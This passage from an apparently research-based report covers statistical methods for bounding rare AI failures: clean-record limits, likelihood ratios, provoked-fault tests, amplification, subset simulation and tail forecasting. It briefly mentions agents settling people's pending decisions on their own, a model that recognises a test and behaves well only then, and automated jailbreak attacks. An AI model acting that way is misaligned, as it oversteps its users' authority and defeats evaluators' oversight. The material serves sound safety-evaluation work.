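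Errors can also affect the steps that follow them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts with a simple baseline in which each step succeeds independently 99 percent of the time, so the chance that every step succeeds falls below one half at step 69. Real agents can do better than this baseline because they sometimes recover from errors, or worse because they sometimes make more errors after the first. In one set of coding runs, a GPT-4 agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time overall, but only 57.2 percent after a failed edit.

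### Why long runs look worse and hazards seem to fall

Comparing short runs with long ones can be misleading, because hard tasks take longer. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), one agent succeeded in 97.2 percent of runs that ended within 20 actions and 14.1 percent of runs that ended after 61 to 100. The paper warns that these groups contain different tasks, so the figures do not show what would happen if the same task ran for longer.

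Pooling different tasks can also make the hazard appear to fall. Suppose half of a company's agents run on unreliable networks and have a constant hazard of 0.5 per hour, while the other half have no hazard. The average hazard starts at 0.25 per hour. After nine hours, nearly all the agents on unreliable networks have had their event, so the average among the remaining agents is below 0.006 per hour, even though no agent's own hazard has changed.

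*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this problem affects a well-known measure of AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, plots how often agents complete tasks against the time people need for them. Other researchers fitted Weibull curves to such data and found shape parameters of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, which would mean that the hazard of failure falls during a task. With those values, the invented team's limit for 72 hours would lie between 28 and 50 percent. But Zhao proves that tasks with different constant hazards, or even rising ones, could produce the same curve.

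Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant or rising. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If it rises with a Weibull shape parameter of 2, they should both succeed as often as one run of a 1.4-hour task. This comparison works even when some tasks are harder than others, provided that runs of any given task are independent and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

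When Zhao applied the method to METR's data, no model showed a clearly falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, the results for all five frontier models suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao acknowledges that the apparent rise could arise because human time is a loose measure of difficulty, and calls for experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

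Although these data concern failure to finish a task rather than settling somebody else's decision, they are a good reason not to assume a falling hazard just because it gives the hypothetical team the lowest limit. Zhao's method can't determine the shape of the team's hazard either, because it needs runs with different outcomes and the team's runs all ended the same way.

### Predicting the time to a first unsafe output

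*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to use censored data without assuming a hazard shape. A model answers the same prompt repeatedly, and its responses are counted up to and including the first unsafe one. The goal is to give each new prompt a lower bound on that number that is correct for, say, 90 percent of prompts. A prompt with a bound of 500 should usually produce no unsafe output in its first 499 responses.

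The method has four steps:

1. Train a program to predict cautious bounds for different prompts. The guarantee does not depend on these predictions being accurate.
2. Take a separate set of prompts and decide how many responses to generate for each. This decision can use chance and the prompt itself, but not the responses.
3. Among the prompts with enough responses to check the predicted bound, find those whose first unsafe response came too early. A prompt that had a one-in-ten chance of receiving enough responses counts ten times, to represent similar prompts that did not.
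4. Choose the least cautious set of bounds whose estimated error rate stays within 10 percent.

The weighting in the third step lets the researchers divide a limited number of responses unevenly among prompts. If they generated ten responses for every prompt, they would almost never see an event with a probability of one in a million. Generating many responses for a random selection of prompts lets them check much higher bounds. They tested the method on simulated data and on prompts from a collection for studying toxic language, using the model Llama 3.2. It gave more reliable risk estimates than the methods they compared it to.

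The method allows successive responses to depend on each other, so it can cover an attacker who changes approach after each reply. However, the prompts must be independent draws from the same population as future prompts, so a bound calibrated on ordinary office questions is not guaranteed to hold for hostile ones. "Unsafe" here means whatever the automatic checker labels as unsafe, so the guarantee does not cover unsafe outputs that the checker misses.

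The calibration no longer holds if evaluators stop early because the responses look safe or continue because they look worrying. The 90 percent figure applies to prompts as a group, so any particular prompt could still be an exception.

Large weights weaken the guarantee. With 10,000 calibration prompts, weights of up to ten and a target of 90 percent, Davidov and colleagues' formula guarantees only 65 percent, at 95 percent confidence over the choice of calibration data. The guarantee rises to about 85 percent if every prompt receives enough responses to check its bound. These are worst-case figures, and actual performance can be much closer to the target.

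The method still gives no information about times beyond the longest sample. Every bound must have some chance of being checked, because otherwise the weight in the third step would be infinite. The invented team could use the same sampling plan by choosing some runs at random before the runs start and watching those for 72 hours. With only 40 runs, little of the method's guarantee would carry over, and a bound for 72 hours would still depend on the few runs that lasted that long.

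Lotan and colleagues adapt this approach to agents whose tasks arrive one after another. They suggest taking some of the runs that users stopped early and continuing them in a sandbox to find out what would have happened. The invented team could do the same with saved copies of its six-hour runs. But resuming a saved run restarts it, with new connections and perhaps new timers, so a fault that needs 72 uninterrupted hours to appear would remain hidden.

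## Weighing the evidence and choosing the size of the test

A longer test costs more, so the invented team has to decide how much evidence it needs before paying for one. The upper limit is not enough to decide this, because a release decision also depends on how plausible the higher rates were before the test and how much damage a wrong decision would do.

### How far a zero should move belief

Suppose the team has narrowed the question to two hypotheses. Either its agent settles 1 percent of pending decisions (*p*₁) or it settles 0.1 percent (*p*₀). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. For *n* independent decisions and no events, it is

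[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

With 200 decisions the ratio is 0.16, so a clean record is about six times as probable from the safer agent. The team multiplies its prior odds of the 1 percent rate by this ratio. If it initially gave that rate a probability of 50 percent, the probability falls to 14 percent, and if it started at 80 percent, the probability falls to 40 percent.

The same record barely helps distinguish a rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.90, which lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to 47.5 percent.

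### The ratio a decision needs

The team can make two mistakes: releasing an agent that has the higher rate, or holding back one that has the lower rate. Kaur turns their costs into a threshold. Let *L* be the cost of a wrongful release divided by the cost of a needless delay, and let *O*₀ be the prior odds on the higher rate. Releasing the agent has the lower expected cost when the odds after the test are at most 1/*L*, so the likelihood ratio has to be no greater than

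τ = 1/(*L* × *O*₀)

With even prior odds, the team's ratio of 0.16 justifies a release only if a wrongful release is at most about six times as bad as a needless delay. That may be true if the worst outcome is a deleted folder with a backup. If the agent can delete a customer's only database, *L* might be 100, and the team would need a ratio of 0.01, which takes 509 clean decisions. If the team also puts the prior odds on the higher rate at four to one, because the previous version had a similar fault, it needs 663 clean decisions.

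Nobody can estimate these losses precisely, but the required number of decisions grows only with the logarithm of *L*, so doubling *L* adds about 77. The choice of the two rates affects the required number much more.

### Sample sizes for different claims

Kaur calculates how many independent clean trials are needed to support several kinds of claim. A false certification occurs when a system with the stated event rate completes the whole test without an event.

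| Claim | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False certification is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift 2-fold towards safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Odds shift 10-fold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The rows about odds compare each rate with half that rate. Rates that are close together take more trials to tell apart, so a 100-fold shift needs 915 trials here but only 509 in the team's comparison of 1 percent with 0.1 percent.

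Seven of the eight public test suites that Kaur checked have at least 299 prompts, enough to support a claim that a model's rate of harmful answers is below 1 percent. The largest has 2,100, too few to keep the chance of false certification below 5 percent when the true rate is 0.1 percent. A model with that rate would give no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench 59 percent of the time.

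Comparing the rates of two systems takes far more data than putting an upper bound on the rate of one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a laboratory needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. If the invented team wants to show that an update halved the rate of auto-resolution, 299 decisions per version will be far too few.

### The evidential ceiling

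Kaur defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result could shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a benchmark, the largest shift towards safety comes from spending the whole budget and seeing no events. If the budget allows *N* trials and the safer hypothesis has a rate *r* times the riskier one, a clean result can reach the threshold τ only for rates above roughly

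*p*_min = −ln τ / [*N*(1 − *r*)]

When 100,000 prompts are used to compare a rate with half that rate, *p*_min for a twofold shift in the odds is about 0.0014 percent, or one in 72,000. If the higher rate is below that, a perfect score on all 100,000 prompts would not halve its odds against the lower one. For behaviours this rare, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. Kaur doesn't claim to know which dangerous behaviours are that rare, because nobody has measured most of their rates.

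Agent tests reach this point much sooner because a six-hour run costs more than a prompt. If the invented team could afford 1,000 runs, *p*_min for a twofold shift would be about one run in 720 (0.14 percent).

### A clean record against one observed failure

A single event in a test is stronger evidence than a clean record when the rate in question is below what Kaur calls the crossing rate, and weaker when it is above. Kaur gives the crossing rate as ln(1/*r*)/[2*n*(1 − *r*)]. For a comparison with half the rate, it is 0.13 percent for 520 prompts and 0.35 percent for the team's 200 decisions.

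In Kaur's main example, at a rate of 1 percent, a clean result on 520 prompts and a single harmful answer both favour the safer model, because a model with that rate should fail about five times. The clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the single failure, but this doesn't show that it would outweigh a failure that pointed the other way. The two results point in opposite directions only at rates below twice the crossing rate. A clean record therefore outweighs an opposing failure only for rates between 0.13 and 0.27 percent with 520 prompts, or between 0.35 and 0.69 percent with 200 decisions.

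This reasoning applies only when the choice is between two rates above zero. If the question is whether the agent can settle a human's decision at all, one confirmed event is enough to show that it can, however many clean runs there are. The team could still argue that the event is rare.

### Tests that provoke the behaviour

A team can get much more evidence from each trial by trying to make the event happen. Kaur replaces the two event rates with two elicitation rates, *q*₁ and *q*₀, which are the chances that a single trial brings out the behaviour if the system is risky and if it is acceptable, respectively. The likelihood ratio for *n* clean trials becomes [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

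In one of Kaur's illustrations, *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, and a single clean trial shifts the odds ninefold. An ordinary benchmark with rates of 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent needs about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as much. A high *q*₁ is not enough if *q*₀ is also high. With *q*₁ still at 0.9 and *q*₀ at 0.85, five clean trials together provide less evidence than the single trial in the first example. If both rates are 0.9, a clean trial provides no evidence, because safe and risky systems would pass equally often. Readers therefore need both rates to interpret a clean result, so publishing only how often an attack succeeds is not enough.

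The invented team could use this to test for the kind of fault that Cursor had. Suppose the laboratory's connection drops in only one run in 100, and a faulty harness then answers the open questions. Forty clean runs are 0.67 times as likely with a faulty harness as with one that never does this. If the team cuts the connection itself in every run, and a faulty harness then answers the questions nine times in ten, two clean runs give a ratio of 0.01.

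The saving depends on knowing *q*₁, which the team has to measure on a positive control, here a harness known to have the fault. To show with 95 percent confidence that *q*₁ is at least 0.9, the fault has to appear in all of 29 control runs. If it appears in ten out of ten, *q*₁ could be as low as 0.74, and two clean runs might shift the odds only 15-fold instead of 100-fold. So part of the work moves from testing the agent to testing the control, although the team can reuse the control for later versions. The result also covers only the fault that the team provoked, so cutting the connection doesn't test whether the model stops waiting and picks a database.

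### How much the assumptions matter

Kaur's sample sizes assume independent trials. If the five decisions in each of the team's runs always share one outcome, the likelihood ratio for a rate of 1 percent against 0.1 percent rises from 0.16 to 0.70, which is much weaker evidence against the higher rate. Missed events weaken the evidence less, provided the scorers miss only a few. If they detect 90 percent of events and the decisions are independent, the ratio is 0.20.

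A more serious problem is that a single fault could spoil every trial. Under Kaur's formula, 100,000 clean prompts provide 72 bits of evidence for a rate of 0.05 percent over a rate of 0.1 percent. Each bit doubles the odds, so they shift by a factor of more than a billion trillion, which is more trust than any real test deserves. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a software error stops the scoring program from recording any events. A risky agent will then produce zero recorded events at least 2 percent of the time, however long the test runs. Even when the alternative is an agent that never misbehaves, a clean record can't shift the odds more than 50-fold.

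A model that recognises the test and behaves well throughout would have much the same effect. Kaur similarly argues that one such policy limits what all the trials together can reveal. Kaur adds that an adaptive method would move the boundary in the testers' favour if the effort it required grew more slowly than the behaviour's rarity. Whether such a method exists is an open question.

### Sizing a test by time

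For an agent that runs continuously, the team may prefer to plan in hours. Suppose a customer wants to run the agent for 30 days (720 hours) and will accept at most a 5 percent chance of any auto-resolution in that time.

With a constant hazard λ, the chance of an event in *D* hours stays at or below 5 percent if λ*D* is at most 0.0513. A clean test of *T* hours puts the upper limit on λ at 2.996/*T*. The team therefore needs

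*T* = (2.996/0.0513) × *D* ≈ 58 × *D*

A 720-hour deployment would require about 42,000 event-free hours of testing, or 4.8 years of agent time. Forty agents running in parallel would complete this in 44 days. If the customer would accept only a 1 percent chance of an event, the required ratio of test time to deployment time rises from 58 to 298. The team's existing 240 hours would support the 5 percent claim for a deployment of about four hours.

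Assuming a constant hazard lets the team use about 7,000 six-hour runs instead of 720-hour runs and finish much sooner if it has enough machines, but it hardly changes the total run time. Fifty-nine complete 720-hour runs without an event would support the same claim however the hazard varied during a run, because an agent with a 5 percent chance of an event per run would pass all 59 just under 5 percent of the time. Those runs would take 42,480 hours, almost the same total as the six-hour runs. However, the six-hour runs would always miss an event triggered by an eight-hour timer, because they would end before it went off.

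### Cars and aircraft

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Such a strict limit is reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure.

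They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge could conclude from a clean test. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, the chance of another *t* hours without a failure, after *t*₀ clean hours, is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run cleanly for some length of time has an even chance of running cleanly for that long again. Engineers would therefore have to watch a billion clean hours, about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of a billion more. For the invented team, assuming a constant hazard, 240 clean hours give a 77 percent chance of a clean 72-hour weekend.

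By this formula, a 95 percent chance of 720 clean hours requires a test only 19 times as long as the deployment, rather than 58 times. The formula averages over the agent's possible rates, whereas the longer test protects against the agent having one of the worse rates. Littlewood and Strigini themselves call the uniform prior unrealistic, but they point out that other reasonable priors don't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

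*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, makes a similar calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that their rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A few million miles would be enough for injuries and ordinary crashes, which are much more common. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that the cars were safe enough to prevent deaths.

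Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the distance in the RAND calculation, but Waymo covered it in service, after deciding by other means that its cars were ready. It uses a separate safety case for release decisions.

Waymo's figures include some null results. The company lists a 100 percent reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where it had none. Over the same distance in Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes, so having none is strong evidence that the cars are safer there. But in Atlanta human drivers would have had about two, and a fleet no safer than them would have had none about 15 percent of the time. The evidence across all five cities is strong, although Quartz (2026) reports that the counts of the worst crashes are still small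 and that critics want more independent evaluation.

### How much prior evidence can save

One reply to these enormous numbers is that engineers rarely start from ignorance. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) let an assessor state a limited prior belief, such as 90 percent confidence that a car is already 100 times safer than human drivers. Their method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that belief gives the most cautious answer.

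With that 90 percent belief, the required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million, but with only 10 percent belief it rises to 476 million. The cautious method can therefore require more testing than the standard calculation.

For a clean record, their formula reduces to the prior odds and likelihood ratio used above. Suppose the invented team has studied its harness and is 90 percent confident that the auto-resolution rate is at most 0.1 percent. To become 95 percent confident that the rate is at most 1 percent, it needs 83 clean decisions. If it starts with 10 percent confidence instead, it needs 569. The 200 decisions it has would bring it to 98 percent confidence if it started at 90 percent, and to 40 percent if it started at 10 percent.

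The result depends heavily on where the 90 percent came from. Littlewood and Strigini show that a prior can easily determine the conclusion. An observer who believes after 1,000 clean hours that a system will probably last a million must have given it nearly even odds of doing so before the test. They also consider a developer whose earlier products all met the target. If the developer started with no opinion, the probability that the next product will succeed after *n* successes in *n* products is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so 90 percent confidence requires eight successes. For the invented team, that means eight earlier harnesses whose true rates were 0.1 percent or less, and showing this by testing would take nearly 3,000 clean decisions per harness.

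Evidence from an earlier version of the same product has a similar weakness, because more testing of the old version can't remove doubt about the change. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a car has completed its 69 million miles and then receives an update. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that the update made the car no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80 percent confidence, it needs about 170 million.

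Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to people who quoted their earlier work as setting a fixed numerical limit. They meant that each kind of evidence can support claims only up to some limit, which shifts with technology. Faster computers had already made much longer simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then became whether the test software and the scoring could be trusted, and the same doubt limits what 100,000 prompts without a failure can show.

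They also argued that good design practice supports a different claim than testing does. It can raise confidence that a fault is absent altogether, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is below a given value. An engineer who finds no timer in the harness's code has that kind of evidence, and it would be a mistake to convert it into a rate such as 0.1 percent just because the formula requires one.

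### Fixing the stopping rule

Before the test starts, the team should write down the claim it wants to make, the exposure at which it will stop, and what it will do if an event occurs. Kaur wants laboratories to register such choices in advance so that they can't reframe the test once they know the result.

Suppose the team plans to release its agent after 299 decisions without an event. An agent with an event rate of 1 percent per decision has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the team can dismiss one event as a glitch, that chance rises to 20 percent. The team may have an honest technical reason for excluding an event, but it has to state the exclusion rule beforehand and apply it to decisions without an event too.

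Extending a test that has had no events doesn't cause this problem. An agent with no events in 400 decisions also had none in the first 200, so the extra decisions can only make a bad agent more likely to fail. The team can check the count every day and stop whenever it likes, as long as the count is zero and includes every decision from the start. If an event occurs during the extension, it counts, and the team can't go back and report the earlier figure. For example, one event in 250 decisions gives an upper limit of about 1.9 percent, which is worse than the 1.49 percent the team had after 200.

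Once an event has occurred, when the team stops does matter. A fixed test of 473 decisions with at most one event supports the same 1 percent limit as 299 with none. But if a team starts with 299 and continues to 473 only if it sees one event, the agent has two ways to pass, and an agent with a 1 percent event rate will pass 7.6 percent of the time. A team that wants to allow for one event can plan from the start to pass the agent after 368 decisions with no events or, if there has been one, to continue to 555 and pass it if there are no more. This keeps the chance below 5 percent.

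An e-value is a more flexible option. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes it as the winnings of someone betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. The invented team could bet against a rate of 1 percent by comparing it with 0.1 percent. It starts with one unit of money, which grows by about 0.9 percent with each clean decision and shrinks by 90 percent with each event. If the true rate is 1 percent or more, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20, so the team can stop and reject that rate as soon as it reaches 20, even if it didn't plan the size of the test.

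With no events, this takes 332 decisions instead of 299. One event adds about 254 more. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds on e-values to let auditors also choose what to test next as results come in. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Bayes factors offer the same freedom only for certain priors and hypotheses.

Some methods that permit flexible stopping work poorly when the count is zero. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a limit that holds at every sample size at once, whatever the number of events. After 200 clean decisions, its formula gives an upper limit of 12 percent. A limit of 1 percent would require about 32,000 clean decisions, because the formula uses the same margin of error for a rate near zero as for a rate near one half.

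## Estimating behaviour too rare to count directly

To show that its agent settles fewer than one pending decision in 100,000, the hypothetical team would have to watch about 300,000 decisions without seeing it happen. If that is too many, the team can make the behaviour more common and calculate the original rate from the raised one, divide the path to the event into stages, or extrapolate from the inputs that come closest to causing it. Each method replaces most of the counting with an assumption, so researchers test it on cases where they can also count the events directly.

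### Making the behaviour common and working back

Safety training often makes a behaviour rarer, and the developer usually still has the earlier version of the model. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the difference between the two versions to estimate how often the trained one fails. In the paper's main example, the model Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned (trained further on selected examples) to write code that compares two secret passwords safely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because how long that test takes can reveal part of the secret.

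Two thousand outputs per model typically contained no failures, either before or after fine-tuning. That puts an upper limit of 0.15 percent on both rates and doesn't show which model is safer. It took a few hundred thousand outputs to confirm that the fine-tuning had helped. ALE needs far fewer, in three steps:

1. Amplify. Each time the model chooses a token, the software calculates the probabilities under both versions and shifts them away from the fine-tuned one. A setting called α controls the shift. At −1 the result is the fine-tuned model, at 0 it is the original, and above 0 it goes past the original towards more failures.
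2. Locate. The researchers sample 128 outputs at each of several values of α and measure how far the outputs have moved from the original model's, without checking any for failures. This shows roughly where failures are common but not yet close to 100 percent. In the password example, the method chose 4.5.
3. Estimate. They sample 1,024 new outputs at that setting and check them all. In the example, 124 failed, or 12 percent. The token probabilities of those failures also show how quickly the failure rate drops as α decreases.

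If *s* is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate at 4.5, the estimate for the fine-tuned model is

12.1% × e^(−5.5*s*)

because 4.5 and −1 are 5.5 units apart. With an invented slope of 1.5, the result is about 3 failures in 100,000 outputs. With a slope of 1.3, it is three times as high. The method therefore depends on measuring the slope well and on the logarithm of the rate following a straight line all the way down.

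Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three. The table shows six of the 12 rates that came from writing whole functions, including the two worst estimates. It also shows estimates from importance sampling, which uses the same outputs but weights each failure by how likely the target model was to write it, compared with the amplified model. This method doesn't need a straight line.

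| Direct count, per 100,000 outputs | ALE | Importance sampling | Counted failures whose code also appeared under amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 10 | 9 | 110 | 0% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.3 | 12% |
| 9 | 17 | 7 | 94% |
| 390 | 1,960 | 515 | 90% |
| 2,900 | 3,400 | 3,000 | 99% |

Importance sampling works well when the amplified model fails in the same ways as the target, but very badly otherwise. The second and third rows come from a task that converts a file from one format to another. Every program that failed in those direct counts used the safe loading function but didn't catch an error, so its failing the security test doesn't show that it was insecure. The amplified model wrote few or no programs of this kind.

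A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026) gives an example of how this can also mislead a straight-line estimate. Suppose a model calls its user a numbskull once in a million replies and a buffoon once in 100,000, while the less safe version often uses "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". Amplification then makes only "numbskull" more common, and working back from the amplified rates gives an estimate of one insult in a million replies, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

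Too much amplification instead makes the estimate too high, because the line flattens as the failure rate approaches 100 percent and the estimate comes from extending the flatter part. When Reichherzer and colleagues measured one unit of α above the chosen setting, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three.

Pernice and Aranguri had developed an earlier form of the method, which fits a line through several settings. They tested it on harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row. The method identified which requests the model would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts about as well as ordinary sampling did, using as little as one-thirtieth of the outputs. This shows that it can rank requests by risk, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately.

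In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more frequent, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the unadjusted model would give them. With 500 outputs, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000. They also found that a rate for one prompt may not hold for a paraphrase. Rewording a question about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent.

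The hypothetical team could try amplification if it has an older model that does settle decisions on its own. The estimate would cover only the model's choices, because changing token probabilities doesn't make a timer fire or a connection drop.

### Splitting the path into stages

For a dropped connection, the team can multiply two rates that are easier to measure. Suppose the connection drops in one of every 100 sessions in customers' logs. The team then cuts the connection on purpose in 60 runs, and the harness answers the open questions in three of them. The estimated rate for this route is 1/100 × 3/60, or one session in 2,000.

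If none of the 60 runs had an event, the upper limit on the second rate would be 4.9 percent, and the limit on the product about 0.05 percent. Direct counting would require about 6,000 runs without an event to reach the same limit. The shortcut assumes that the one-in-100 figure is accurate and that cutting the connection has the same effect as a natural drop.

Structural engineers have used a general version of this idea, called subset simulation, for more than two decades. They define a series of stages that lead to the failure and calculate

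P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(failure, given the last stage)

Five factors of one in ten give one in 100,000. To estimate such a rate to within about 10 percent, ordinary sampling needs around 10 million cases. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, put the cost of subset simulation at about 100,000. It works as follows:

1. Generate ordinary cases and score each one by how close it came to the failure.
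2. Keep the closest tenth, and use the lowest score among them as a threshold.
3. Create new cases by making small random changes to the ones kept, rejecting any that fall below the threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the failure itself, then multiply the fractions.

The score is the difficult part because an agent either deleted the folder or didn't, whereas the load on a bridge can be measured by degree. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the ideal score would be the chance that the event eventually happens from the current point. At the start of the run, that chance is the rate the tester is trying to find.

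SCARCE learns a score from examples. It converts each case into a list of numbers taken from inside a neural network, then measures how close they are to the numbers for known failures. Wang and colleagues first tested it on a program that reads handwritten digits, using a million slightly altered copies of each image to find the true error rate. Over 100 images, the true rate averaged 0.403 percent. SCARCE's estimates averaged 0.402 to 0.403 percent, while a conventional subset simulation gave 0.96 percent. SCARCE was accurate here, but an average error rate of one in 250 is high enough to measure by direct counting.

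Their second test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. An automated attacker made up to 20 attempts at each of 2,016 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, and at a given attempt, 5 to 25 percent of its attacks succeeded. To make the event rare, Wang and colleagues multiplied these rates by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as one in 1,000. SCARCE's estimates differed from the resulting figures by 2.6 percent on average, but those figures came from limited samples and were uncertain by about 28 percent either way. Since the rarity came mostly from the assumed share of attackers, the test provides little evidence of whether SCARCE can find jailbreaks that are rare even among attacks.

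The jailbreak estimates also needed a correction, because a high score and a real jailbreak aren't the same thing. SCARCE multiplies the estimated rate of high scores by

precision / recall

where precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are real jailbreaks, and recall is the share of real jailbreaks that score high. When Wang and colleagues switched to another style of attack and kept the old correction, the error rose to about 42 percent. Recalculating the correction reduced it to 2.9 percent, but that requires labelled examples of the new attack. A team that has never recorded an event would have to get its examples from a positive control.

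SCARCE guarantees that, under its assumptions, there is at most a 5 percent chance that its estimate is more than 20 times the true rate. A team can use this to calculate a lower bound on the true rate, but a safety claim requires an upper bound.

Staged methods can also fail to find the behaviour and return an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a way of scoring estimates that still works when the estimate is zero and lets the user penalise underestimates more than overestimates. They tested a staged method on small models that predicted a single token. It was often the most accurate when both kinds of error counted equally, but another method that tended to overestimate could score better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. A zero from a staged method means that the search found nothing,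 so it can't go into the formula for an upper limit as though it were a count from independent trials.

### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone inputs

A yes-or-no result doesn't show how close the model came to failing. Two prompts may both produce a safe answer, although one would produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of a harmful answer for every prompt in a test, then use the highest probabilities to predict how high they would be in a much larger set of prompts.

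The method converts each prompt's failure probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high. A straight line fitted to these points is extended to rarer prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third. If the line continues, −ln *p* drops by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a failure probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

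The method assumes that the line stays straight and that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts seen in deployment. Jones and colleagues checked the method by holding back most of a large set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the observed value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72 percent of the forecasts were that close, and 34 percent were below the observed value.

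The table converts their average errors, which they report on a logarithmic scale, into ratios between the predicted and observed values.

| Quantity predicted | Typical ratio, in either direction |
|---|---|
| Highest chance that any prompt produces one exact harmful sentence | 50 |
| Chance that the exact sentence appears at least once in use, from 1,000 test prompts | 20 |
| Share of prompts likely to draw out a key harmful word, from 1,000 test prompts | 6 |
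| Highest chance that any prompt produces an answer containing the key word | 1.5 |
| Highest chance of choosing a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question | 1.15 |

Although 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the typical ratio was 50, so some of the misses were very large. The last two ratios look good partly because the probabilities were high, which leaves less room for a large ratio. Forecasts for answers containing the key word were still off by 17 percentage points on average.

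Jones and colleagues had mostly based their forecasts on the probability of one fixed sentence, because sampling many answers to every prompt took a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues improved on this by estimating the probability of any harmful answer. They then used 30 percent of 7,725 prompts to predict the worst cases in the other 70 percent. The predictions were close, but the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and the random split put paraphrases of the same questions in both.

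Forecasting was harder with real prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the forecast to toxic messages that people had sent to chatbots, and predicted how likely the worst one was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of another 2,050.

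They give two reasons: the line may curve upwards beyond the tested prompts, or people may send a dangerous kind of prompt that is too rare to appear in the test. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of prompts. A test of 44 prompts would usually contain no such attacks, while a deployment of 891 would usually contain at least one. If the 44 test prompts include none of these attacks, no method of fitting the line to them can show what the attacks would do.

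Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In that experiment, training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures much less likely. But without a safeguard, training could improve the forecast by making the model worse. In one run without a safeguard, the highest chance of leaking a password rose from 11 percent to over 50 percent.

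The hypothetical team would need a probability for each of its 200 decisions instead of a yes or no. If all 40 runs used the same five questions, the team would have only five different inputs to fit, no matter how many times it repeated them.

### Single responses and long agent runs

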